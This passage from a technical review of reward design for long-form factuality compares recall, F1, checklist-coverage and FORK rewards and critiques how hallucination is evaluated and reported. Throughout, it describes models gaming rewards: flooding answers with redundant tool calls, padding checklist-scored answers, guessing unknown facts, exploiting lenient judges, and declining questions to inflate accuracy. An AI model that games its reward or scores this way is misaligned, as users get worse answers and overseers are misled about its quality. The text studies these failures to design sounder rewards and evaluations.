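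The target adjusts to what the model can already state correctly. If that is only six facts about the chemist, the model can get full recall with those six, without inventing more. The method can't teach the model new facts, a limit Li and colleagues accept deliberately. If the untrained model never states a correct fact about someone, the list is empty and the designer has to decide separately what reward an abstention should get.

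Li and colleagues tested different weights for the three rewards on Qwen2.5-14B. The first three result columns are for LongWiki, a benchmark built from Wikipedia articles, with K = 32. The last column shows the win rate against the untrained model on LongFact.

| Rewards used | Recall | Precision | F1@32 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.511 | – |
| List recall and precision | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.508 | 95.0% |
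| All three | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.568 | 94.6% |
| List precision and truth | 0.434 | 0.679 | 0.464 | 49.2% |
| Truth only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.422 | 36.8% |

Without a reward for recall, the model became much more precise but lost a third or more of its recall. With a reward for recall but none for truth outside the list, precision fell slightly. The full combination of rewards improved both precision and recall. The loss of recall occurred only on LongWiki; on LongFact, training on truth alone raised recall slightly, from 0.614 to 0.633.

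A simpler reward came close to the full method. Starting from a version of the model that had already learned to reason, Li and colleagues compared three rewards:

| Reward | LongWiki: recall, precision | LongFact: recall, precision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supported claims | 0.472, 0.647 | 0.406, 0.780 |
| The same, plus the number of claims | 0.616, 0.568 | 0.652, 0.757 |
| Full method of Li and colleagues | 0.663, 0.597 | 0.668, 0.783 |

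Rewarding the number of claims accounted for most of the gain in recall. Basing the target on the model's own knowledge added between two and five percentage points to both recall and precision. It also raised the win rate against the starting model on LongFact from 70.3% to 79.3%. This suggests the additional content was more useful, but the judge assessed factuality and comprehensiveness, so it may not have penalized filler much.

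The full method also penalizes length. The penalty starts at 850 tokens and grows to a full point at 2,048. In the run that started from the untrained 14-billion-parameter model, responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 and leveled off. The results therefore don't show how the recall reward would behave without a length penalty.

### Rewarding recall alone

A model can learn to include everything if its reward increases with coverage and doesn't penalize extra content. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw this in *One Policy Is Enough* when they trained a model to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. Each question came with a list of the correct calls, 3.15 on average. One version of the reward was the share of those calls that the model made with the right arguments.

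After 100 training steps on this reward, the model made 18.33 tool calls per question, and half of them repeated a tool it had already used. It selected 98.25% of the correct tools, but only 19.70% of its calls were to a correct one. In 97% of cases, it used up its call budget without answering the question.

Replacing recall with F1 fixed this. The model then made 3.06 calls per question and always finished, with 94.33% precision and 89.98% recall in choosing tools. If a question needs three calls and the model makes 18, including the right three, its recall is 1 but its F1 is 2 × 3/(18 + 3), or 0.29. Repeating a correct call lowers F1 further.

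The formula is the same as for F1@K, with K equal to the number of calls the question requires, but the tool reward also specifies which calls count. A nineteenth call to an irrelevant tool lowers the score even if the call runs without error, whereas F1@K would give a true but irrelevant claim about immigration law the same credit as a fact about Leon Wildes.

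## Scoring against a checklist of what the answer should contain

With a key-point checklist, a designer decides in advance which facts earn credit, as with the list of correct tool calls for the chemistry questions. The checklist depends on the question, not on the model's answer, so the model can't shorten it, and leaving out a listed point lowers the score.

### Building and scoring the list

For their 2026 experiment, Wang and colleagues built a checklist for each question in these steps:

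1. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a list of key points from the question and, where there is one, the reference text.
2. They mark each point as required or optional.
3. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, merges the two drafts and removes duplicates. It marks a point as required if either draft did.
4. It orders the points by importance and keeps at most 25.

In a pilot with 75 questions, lists from these two models covered what a range of other strong models said in their answers.

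During training, a judge reads each answer once. It labels every sentence as supported or not, and marks every point on the list as covered or missing. If the answer covers r_c of the r_t required points and o_c of the o_t optional ones, its coverage score is

$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c<r_t\\[2mm] 0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c=r_t\end{cases}$$

Optional points earn nothing until the answer covers all the required ones. If a list has no optional points, the highest possible score is 0.8.

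Suppose the list for the little-known chemist has four required points (her field, where she taught, her year of birth and her main prize) and two optional ones (her country of birth and her doctoral supervisor). An answer saying that she was a chemist, was born in France and taught in Lyon covers two required points and scores 0.4. Her country of birth doesn't count until all four required points are covered. Adding her year of birth raises the score to 0.6, and adding the prize raises it to 0.9, because her country of birth now counts too. Naming the supervisor brings it to 1.

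### Three ways to add correctness

Coverage alone doesn't penalize false statements, so the reward also needs a term for correctness. Wang and colleagues use G, their all-or-nothing mark for an answer in which every factual sentence is supported. There are three obvious ways to combine it with coverage:

- A multiplicative gate, G × C, pays for coverage only if the whole answer is correct.
- A weighted sum, 0.5G + 0.5C, pays for each separately.
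- A three-part sum, 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R, adds a small term for relevance. R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise.

The table applies them to four answers about the chemist. The full answer covers all six points, and the version with an error adds a false statement about something not on the list. The thin answer says only that she was a chemist who taught in Lyon. Suppose the judge prefers both full answers to the untrained model's answer, but doesn't prefer either of the other two to it.

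| Answer | Coverage alone | Gate | Weighted sum | Three-part sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, no error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full, one error | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thin, no error | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sums reduce the penalty for an error, but they still score the thin answer above the full one with a single error, because half the reward remains all-or-nothing. An answer that says nothing also gets 0.5 from the sums, compared with 0 from the gate, unless it is so short that it fails the format check.

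The best answer can therefore contain more claims under the gate than under the weighted sum. If the chances of being right are the same as in the earlier biography, and the judge credits a point only when the answer gets it right, the best answer under the gate makes five claims, leaving out only the supervisor, and scores 0.489 on average. Under the weighted sum, the best answer makes three claims (chemist, Lyon and 1902) and scores 0.679 on average.

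This order reverses when the model makes many errors. Under the gate, extra content is worth adding if it raises coverage by a larger percentage than it lowers the pass rate. Under the sum, it is worth adding if the absolute rise in coverage is larger than the absolute fall in the pass rate. Roughly, the gate encourages more content than the sum does when the pass rate is higher than coverage, and less when it is lower. Untrained Qwen3-4B's average pass rate is lower, at 0.21 against coverage of 0.46. The gate also gives the model less to learn from, because every answer earns 0 in a group where none passes, while the sum can still give a fuller answer a higher reward than a thinner one.

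### Results on two models

Wang and colleagues trained both of their models on the two sums and on coverage alone. Another version used no checklist and added to G both the relevance term and a bonus for the number of supported sentences, much as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had done with factual precision.

| Model and reward | Answers fully supported | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
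|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Correctness, detail, relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Correctness, coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Correctness, coverage, relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Coverage alone | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| DeepSeek 8B, untrained | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
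| Correctness, detail, relevance | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Correctness, coverage | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Correctness, coverage, relevance | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| Coverage alone | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

(The second DeepSeek row corrects the probable swap with the all-or-nothing reward in the paper's main table.)

Training on coverage alone gave the fullest answers but more than halved the share of fully supported ones on Qwen3-4B. Each sum improved support and coverage on both models. For Qwen3-4B, the gain in coverage is larger than it looks because the untrained model's figure includes the implausibly high score on biographies written from memory. Without that benchmark, coverage rose from 0.48 to 0.65 with the three-part sum and to 0.71 with coverage alone.

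On the DeepSeek model, the simpler sum did at least as well on the factual tasks as the three-part one. In the main table, it had much better support at nearly the same coverage. The paper's results for individual benchmarks with the three-part sum average to 0.451 for support and 0.436 for coverage. These averages differ from the main table and put the simpler sum ahead on both measures.

The relevance term mattered more outside the factual tasks. Without it, the sum of correctness and coverage lowered the win rate in creative writing on both models. Adding it raised the rate from 0.180 to 0.292 on Qwen3-4B and from 0.028 to 0.058 on the DeepSeek model. This is a large effect for a term with a weight of 0.1, but the term trains the model to win pairwise comparisons, which the writing test also uses. Similarly, CL-bench scores answers with checklists, so its results favor models trained on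 checklists. With these caveats, the three-part sum was the only reward that beat the untrained model on support, CL-bench and creative writing for both models.

### Whether gates are worse than sums

Wang and colleagues argue against gates because they think a single unsupported sentence shouldn't erase the credit for a well-covered answer, and that gated rewards share the weakness of pure correctness rewards on other tasks. However, their paper doesn't list a gated reward among the versions compared or report results for one. Two rewards did badly on CL-bench and creative writing: correctness alone and (on the DeepSeek model) correctness with detail and relevance. Neither has a coverage term, so unlike a gated reward, they can give full reward to an answer that misses most of the checklist. The argument may be right for models that rarely write an error-free answer, but these experiments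 don't test it.

A direct comparison on a different task favored the gate. In *LongTraceRL*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions that require following a chain of facts through very long documents. Their checklist was the people, places and things along the chain, and the score was the share that the response mentioned. Qwen3-4B averaged 59.0 on five benchmarks when only responses with the right final answer could earn this score, and 57.1 when every response could. Without the gate, the model also got fewer final answers right during training, although its total reward was higher. Lin and colleagues attribute this to listing names from the documents without working out the answer. However, their gate checks only the final answer, so it is much easier to pass than one that checks every sentence.

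*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also compares gates of different strictness, though its conditions concern medical content. The method that grouped checklist items and required all of them in each group scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. Giving partial credit within groups scored 36.3, so the paper doesn't claim that the hard requirement is better. Merging all the groups into one pass/fail condition scored 36.9, but coverage fell slightly, from 35.0 to 33.5. With that single condition, about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers had identical rewards within the set, so the model learned nothing from them.

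A gate therefore makes most sense for a condition that the model already meets fairly often. When almost every attempt at a long answer contains some error, a designer should measure the pass rate before choosing a gate.

### FORK: precision over necessary sentences

Replacing G with a graded score avoids the choice between a gate and a half-weight for perfection. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a reward, called FORK. It combines checklist recall with a stricter kind of precision, in which a sentence counts only if it is correct and necessary.

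A grader first splits the answer into sentences and decides which of them help to cover each point on the checklist. Every covered point has one unit of credit to share equally among its sentences. If three sentences make the same point, each gets a third. The grader then sets a threshold for the answer, and a sentence counts as necessary (N_i = 1) if its total credit reaches it. A separate check sets C_i to 1 if everything in the sentence is correct. For n sentences,

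$$\text{Prec}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i N_iC_i,\qquad \text{FORK}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{Prec}\times\text{Rec}}{\beta^2\,\text{Prec}+\text{Rec}}$$

where Rec is the weighted share of checklist points covered. Here β sets the importance of recall relative to precision and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.

Suppose the chemist's six points have equal weight and each takes one sentence. With β = 1, the full answer with one extra false sentence has precision 6/7 and recall 1, so it scores 0.92. The thin answer has perfect precision but recall of only 1/3, so it scores 0.5. FORK therefore ranks the fuller answer higher, unlike the gate and both sums. Saying "I don't know" scores 0. Even true filler lowers the score, because it lengthens the answer without adding anything necessary.

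Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts with checklists, then had GPT-5.4 grade its answers to new ones.

| Reward | Checklist recall | Precision | Win rate against the untrained model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage alone | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage with two general items | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
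| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Rewarding coverage alone nearly quadrupled the length of the answers, and the judge almost always preferred the untrained model's. (The paper's abstract compares FORK's 68.0% win rate with one of 10.6%, but its results table assigns the 10.6% to a method that adds checklist items during training.) FORK kept about three quarters of the gain in recall, and with β = 1.25 it kept the whole gain, reaching 35.8% recall and 49.0% precision. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions where breadth matters more, FORK gave up more recall, scoring 58.9% compared with 64.4% for coverage alone.

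Training with FORK made the model's answers more complete and safer, but no more truthful or relevant. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judge rated factual correctness at 4.90 for the untrained model, 3.77 after training on coverage and 4.81 after FORK. FORK raised completeness from 4.83 to 5.73 and safety from 5.46 to 6.06, while relevance barely changed.

The harmonic mean matters because a high value on one measure can't make up for a very low value on the other. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average of precision and recall instead, recall rose only to 26.2%, while precision reached 55.3%. A simple average lets the model earn reward for short, accurate answers, the same weakness the weighted sums have.

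Judging which sentences are necessary is the least reliable step. The training grader's verdicts on necessity correlated at 0.53 with those of stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. But in a test on 40 answers, removing the sentences with the least credit barely reduced recall until 40% of the text was gone. Sharing credit also discourages repetition, which F1 alone may not. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write critiques that matched human ones. With a recall reward, the models wrote far too many critiques. With an F1 reward, the model eventually repeated the same critique, and the team had to tell the judge to check for repetition.

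### Wrong and incomplete checklists

A checklist can include the facts an answer should contain, but not every way the answer could go wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified almost 13,000 checklist items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, while only 8.6% went to items that checked for errors or unwanted content. They trained a model on such checklists using a strong judge. Judges who saw the checklists preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but the same judges without the checklists preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Completeness improved by about one point out of seven, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

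Adding general items to the list helps only a little. In the FORK experiments, the two general items in the table required answers to be necessary and factually correct. They raised the win rate only from 3.1% to 4.3%, probably because they were two items among many. A separate term for correctness or precision has more influence.

Designers can look for loopholes before training by editing answers and checking how the reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with 300 medical cases. With the usual reward, which sums over checklist items, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the checklists before reinforcement learning starts.

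If a point on the list is wrong, the reward pushes every answer toward the error. Wang and colleagues merge two drafts, which reduces omissions but can keep the mistakes of both. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a medical point only if three models propose it independently. A model trained on these lists scored 32.7 on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, compared with 23.6 to 26.0 for models trained on lists from a single model. However, its accuracy on a test of following exact instructions fell from 87% to 45%, whereas accuracy with single-model lists stayed above 80%. Requiring agreement also removes correct points that only one drafter thought of.

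### Points that the model doesn't know

A checklist drawn from a reference text may include facts that the model never learned. If a wrong statement counts the same as a missing one, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. When Wang and colleagues' DeepSeek model wrote biographies from memory, training on coverage alone raised its output from 13 to 31 factual sentences per answer, but its coverage of the listed facts stayed at 0.05.

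Adding G deters such guesses only while the answer might still be free of errors. With four required points, each is worth 0.1 in the weighted sum. If the rest of the chemist's biography is certain to be correct, a guess at a required point raises the expected reward only when it is more than 83% likely to be right. If the rest has a 20% chance of being error-free, the threshold drops to 50%, and if it already contains an error, any guess raises the expected reward. Qwen3-4B's biographies from memory fit this pattern. After training on the weighted sum, all of them contained errors, and they had about 18 factual sentences instead of 15.

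FORK doesn't solve this problem either. When each point takes one sentence and a wrong sentence covers nothing, its score with β = 1 has the same form as F1@K, with K equal to the number of points on the list. So a guess at a listed fact again needs at most a 0.5 chance of being right to raise the expected score, and at most 0.39 with β = 1.25.

Zhu and colleagues discourage invention by giving each point +1 if the answer gets it right, 0 if it is missing and −1 if it is wrong. This is the per-claim reward with λ = 1, applied to a fixed list, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. The score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 32.7 to 36.4, although that benchmark doesn't separate invented facts from other faults. The penalty could be larger where errors do more harm. Zhu and colleagues also add two general items on factual correctness and appropriateness,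 because the −1 applies only to listed points and not to false statements about something else.

Another remedy is to build the checklist from points the model can already state correctly, as Li and colleagues do with their lists of known facts. A designer who wants to keep an outside checklist could sample several answers from the model before training and drop the points that none of them gets right. If the model can search for information, those points should stay, because it should learn to look them up.

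### Judge errors and cost

A judge can credit a point that the answer doesn't make, and a model trained on that judge's scores then produces more such answers. Mahmoud and colleagues tested two judges and found that, before training, the weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly accepted about 10% of medical items and GPT-OSS-120B about 5%. They also had a panel of three stronger models check the newly credited items. During training, the share that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

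Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. Sometimes an item asked for several things and the judge gave credit for an answer that had only one. In other cases, the judge inferred a statement the answer never made, or accepted a related idea as the one required. Writing each item as a single, specific fact should help with the first kind and may reduce the others. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls credit for absent content "Vacuous Credit". It adds explicit checks that the required information or action is there, and reports better results than fixed checklists on medical tasks.

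Mahmoud and colleagues say weak judges remain common partly because stronger ones cost more. Writing the lists is a one-time expense, but judging adds to the cost at every update. Zhu and colleagues use 256 answers per update and an average of 11.5 items per list, which requires about 2,900 verdicts. Wang and colleagues need two readings of each answer, one for the support labels and the coverage of all points, and another for the relevance term. FORK also requires the grader to match sentences to points and set a threshold.

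To save on expensive checks during training, Mahmoud and colleagues developed a stopping signal that uses no judge. The model writes answers with the checklist in its prompt, and they measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the checklist. In all four main runs, this gap narrowed as the stronger judges' scores rose, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing near the point where real quality peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

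## Judging a trained model for truth and usefulness together

A model can make fewer false statements because it knows more, because it has learned which claims to drop, or because it writes less and declines more often. No single score can separate these causes. To judge whether a new model really hallucinates less, a tester has to compare it with its predecessor and measure both the drop in errors and what the new model no longer says.

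### A test procedure

1. Choose several hundred prompts that played no part in training or in the decision when to stop it. Include broad questions, narrow ones, questions about a supplied document, and questions about invented people, where declining is the right answer.
2. Write a key-point checklist for each broad question before generating any answers.
3. Run both models with the same system prompt, tools, reasoning effort and length limit.
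4. Mark the abstentions, then split the other answers into claims. Merge duplicates and label irrelevant claims.
5. Check both models' claims in one batch, using the same verifier and evidence and hiding which model wrote which answer.
6. Have people check a sample of accepted and rejected claims from each model.
7. Compare the models prompt by prompt, and give a margin of error for each difference.

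The tester should report six measures side by side: pass rate, factual precision, correct claims per prompt, coverage, abstention rate, and preference at matched length. The first three depend on how abstentions are counted. Because abstentions can raise the pass rate, the tester should separately report the share of prompts that got an error-free answer containing claims. Each abstention should count as zero correct claims.

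Precision is undefined for an answer that makes no claims, and how such answers are handled can decide the result. Amatya and colleagues tested a model that usually replied to general requests with a few words. Its precision was 10.1% when answers without claims scored zero and 78.1% when they were left out.

Preference is the hardest measure to control for length. A tester can compare only pairs of answers whose lengths differ by less than 10%, but few pairs will remain if the new model has become much briefer. It also helps to ask the predecessor for answers as short as the new model's. If those answers are equally precise and contain as many correct claims, the training achieved no more than a request for brevity would have.

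OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead adjusts scores for length. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, it subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol before the adjustment (58.4 to 55.6) but lower after it (56.5 to 57.0). The adjustment corrects for padding, but it can also hide lost content, because a model that omits a few checklist items gets some of the points back for being brief. Readers therefore need both the adjusted and unadjusted scores, which the card provides.

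### Reading the measures together

| Change from the predecessor | What it usually indicates | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Precision up, correct claims flat | The model dropped mostly false claims | Coverage, in case vague claims replaced specific ones |
| Precision up, correct claims down | The model says less and lost true content along with false | Correct claims lost for each false one removed |
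| Precision and correct claims up, preference down | The model adds filler | Both measures again, without irrelevant or repeated claims |
| Pass rate up, precision flat, fewer claims | Answers got shorter but no more reliable | The predecessor's pass rate at the same length |
| Accuracy on attempted questions up, abstentions up | The model declines more | Right and wrong answers as shares of all questions |

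The second pattern is an improvement if λ, the harm of a wrong claim divided by the benefit of a correct one, is greater than the number of correct claims lost for each false one removed. In the 2025 experiment with an all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3-4B lost about 0.2 correct claims for each false one removed on biographies, a good trade for almost any user. On LongFact it lost about five, so the training helped only users for whom a wrong claim does more than five times as much harm as a correct one does good.

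The fourth pattern follows from multiplying probabilities. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, cutting answers from 20 claims to five more than doubles the pass rate, even though the model is no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

A judge can also prefer a model's answers less often after training that raises precision only slightly. Amatya and colleagues reproduced FLAME, a method that teaches a model to prefer its more precise answers, on a 70-billion-parameter model. The model's biographies scored 54.2 for precision, compared with 51.6 after standard training, but a judge preferred its answers in only 37.7% of comparisons. Adjusting for length raised this only to 38.6%, so length doesn't explain the loss. The published win rate was 51.2%, and the reproduction's substitute reward models and newer judge may partly explain the difference.

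### Scores that leave out refusals

Some tests compute accuracy only over the questions that a model attempts, so a model can score higher by declining questions it would get wrong. KnowRL, which rewards declining more than answering wrongly, is an example of this problem. Amatya and colleagues ran its published model on 500 SimpleQA questions with the original scoring and reproduced the reported improvement.

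| | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Questions attempted | 449 | 35 |
| Right answers | 9 | 2 |
| Reported accuracy | 2.00% | 5.71% |

The reported accuracy almost tripled while the number of right answers fell from nine to two. Two right answers out of 35 are also too few to establish a gain in accuracy, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. One improvement is that wrong answers fell from 440 to 33. A user who wants fewer errors might welcome that, but the model didn't learn more facts.

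Leading models differ in the same way. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 2,104 short questions that models answer from memory. GPT-5 mini was right on 49.6% of the questions it attempted, and o4-mini on 22.9%. But GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of all questions, so it gave fewer right answers overall, 16.0% compared with 20.4%. It also gave fewer wrong answers, about 16% of all questions compared with 69%.

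The opposite choice of denominator can make a knowledgeable model look bad. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and guessing, but only 15th on its "non-hallucination rate". That rate is the share of questions a model declines, out of those it doesn't get right. Suppose one model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20, while another gets 20 right and 30 wrong and declines 50. The first makes fewer errors but scores worse, because it answers wrongly on half of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with 37.5% for the second. Reporting right, wrong and declined answers as shares of all questions avoids both distortions.

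### How FACTS Grounding disqualifies evasive answers

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines an all-or-nothing check of accuracy with a test of whether the answer is useful. It uses 1,719 prompts, each with a document and a request that calls for a long answer. Three judge models each check whether the prompt and document support every claim that needs support, and whether the answer adequately addresses the request. If all three rate the answer as inadequate, it counts as inaccurate even if every claim is supported.

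One example is a request for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is true but gives no reasons, so the rule disqualifies it.

Jacovi and colleagues report that the rule lowered scores by 1% to 5%. Averaged across judges, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score fell the most, from 85.8% to 82.9%, dropping it from first place. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell the least, from 62.1% to 61.7%.

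The rule is deliberately lenient, so these small effects don't show that evasive answers were rare. In a test on 450 labeled answers, the least sensitive judge seems to have caught only 19% of the inadequate ones, and because all three judges have to agree, together they can't catch more than that. (This assumes that inadequate answers count as positives in the test. The paper doesn't say so, but no other reading fits the small number of disqualifications.) The rule deters empty answers, but it can't replace a measure of coverage because it is pass/fail, and an answer that gives only one of three requested reasons might still qualify.

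The second version, from December 2025, keeps the prompts and the eligibility check but uses two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, at 74.2%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, and GPT-5 scored 69.6%.

The judges' mistakes make the absolute scores hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 answers. By their published error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 75 answers, 42 of which people had found fully supported. GPT-5 rejected 115, 69 of which people had accepted. More than half of each judge's rejections were false alarms. Judges can wrongly reject long answers more often than short ones, so a model that has learned to write less may look more accurate partly for that reason. The hand check in step 6 should therefore include rejected claims from both models being judged.

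FACTS Multimodal, a companion test with questions about images, measures content more directly. People list the essential facts for each question, and an answer counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers, compared with 58.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it covered the essential facts in 59.9%, compared with Gemini's 67.7%, and its combined score was 44.1%, compared with 46.9%. A test for contradictions alone would have ranked GPT-5 higher. When Cheng and colleagues validated the coverage judge, they set the cutoff at half of the essential facts, so even this test may pass answers with substantial gaps.

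### What system cards report

System cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safety measures, report factual errors in several units that aren't interchangeable. According to AIgazine, a secondary source, the card for GPT-5.2 Thinking reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. Neither rate shows whether the newer model's answers contain as much correct information as the older model's. OpenAI's earlier comparison of gpt-5-thinking with three other models, published in 2025, is more informative because it includes the number of correct claims per answer.

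The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It reports how often Astra's new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI concludes that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither measure counts correct claims, so a briefer or vaguer answer could improve both.

The choice of conversations may also favor the newer model. A model with different weaknesses can do better on prompts that an older model failed, even if it is no more accurate in general. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use, but this doesn't address the bias in the comparison. Testers can avoid that bias by selecting prompts without looking at either model's errors.

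Even the headline figure can be unstable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived versions of the announcement. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, setup and run. The gap between the models barely changed, at 8.0 and 7.4 points, so the comparison is more reliable than either rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the card doesn't give the number of test items for the internal hallucination benchmark. Without that number, readers can't calculate a margin of error.

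Anthropic reports that on factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score. A user might prefer Mythos 5.1 if they can easily check its answers and Mythos 5 if they can't.

In their 2026 comparison of rewards, Wang and colleagues report pass rate, coverage, number of factual sentences and preference, which is close to the full set of measures. But the count of factual sentences includes false ones, and they tested preference on separate creative-writing prompts, so their results can't show whether readers preferred the factual answers that covered more of the checklist.

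### Five training methods on the same model

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods and tested every version on the same questions with the same judge and verifier. The methods were FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and FAITH, which adds an estimate of the model's knowledge to each prompt. The table shows some of the results. The SimpleQA column gives right and wrong answers as shares of all questions.

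| Training | Supported claims per biography | Precision | Precision after removing irrelevant claims | TruthfulQA, right | SimpleQA, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% | 3.4%, 15.4% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% | 3.2%, 11.7% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% | 3.2%, 15.5% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% | 3.2%, 14.6% |
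| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% | 5.2%, 53.4% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% | 4.9%, 95.1% |

No method was significantly better than the untrained model overall. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but its answers averaged three words. The reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues produced one small but significant gain, raising F1@20 on biographies from 0.325 to 0.342 after irrelevant claims were removed.

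The same model gave more than three times as many wrong answers to SimpleQA questions as the untrained one, because it declined to answer 41% of them instead of 81%. Anyone who tested only its biographies would have missed this. The model behaved almost identically after the first stage of training, in which it only imitated examples, so the reward wasn't the cause. To see what a reward changed, a designer should therefore also test the model just before reinforcement learning.

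Filler rates need the same kind of comparison. Filler appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with this reward, which gives credit for filler. But the share was between 36% and 46% for all the methods that produced long answers, so these figures don't show that the reward caused the model to write more filler.

Removing irrelevant claims lowered these methods' precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general requests. These figures probably overstate the drop, because the filter also removed many relevant claims. When two of the researchers checked it, 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant.

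### Choices that move scores more than training does

Several choices in the evaluation changed the results more than the training methods did:

- Replacing web search with the subject's Wikipedia article as evidence lowered precision by about 20 points. It also moved FLAME and the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues from below the untrained model to above it.
- A different judge changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%.
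- Raising K from 20 to 23 was enough to make the one significant gain on biographies disappear.

Even repeating the same procedure gives different results. Two runs of the claim extractor produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. When Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice on 64 prompts, its F1@100 differed by 1.5 points. Both models' answers should therefore go through the verifier together, and a score from one paper is a poor baseline for a model tested in another.

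The study is stronger evidence about evaluation than about the five methods. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, using small adapters, and trained the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues for only about a tenth of its original steps. They ran FAITH without its final stage, which corrects answers using retrieved evidence. FactAlign's published model improved on its starting model by 2.7 points of F1@100, so full training might produce gains that the common benchmark didn't show.
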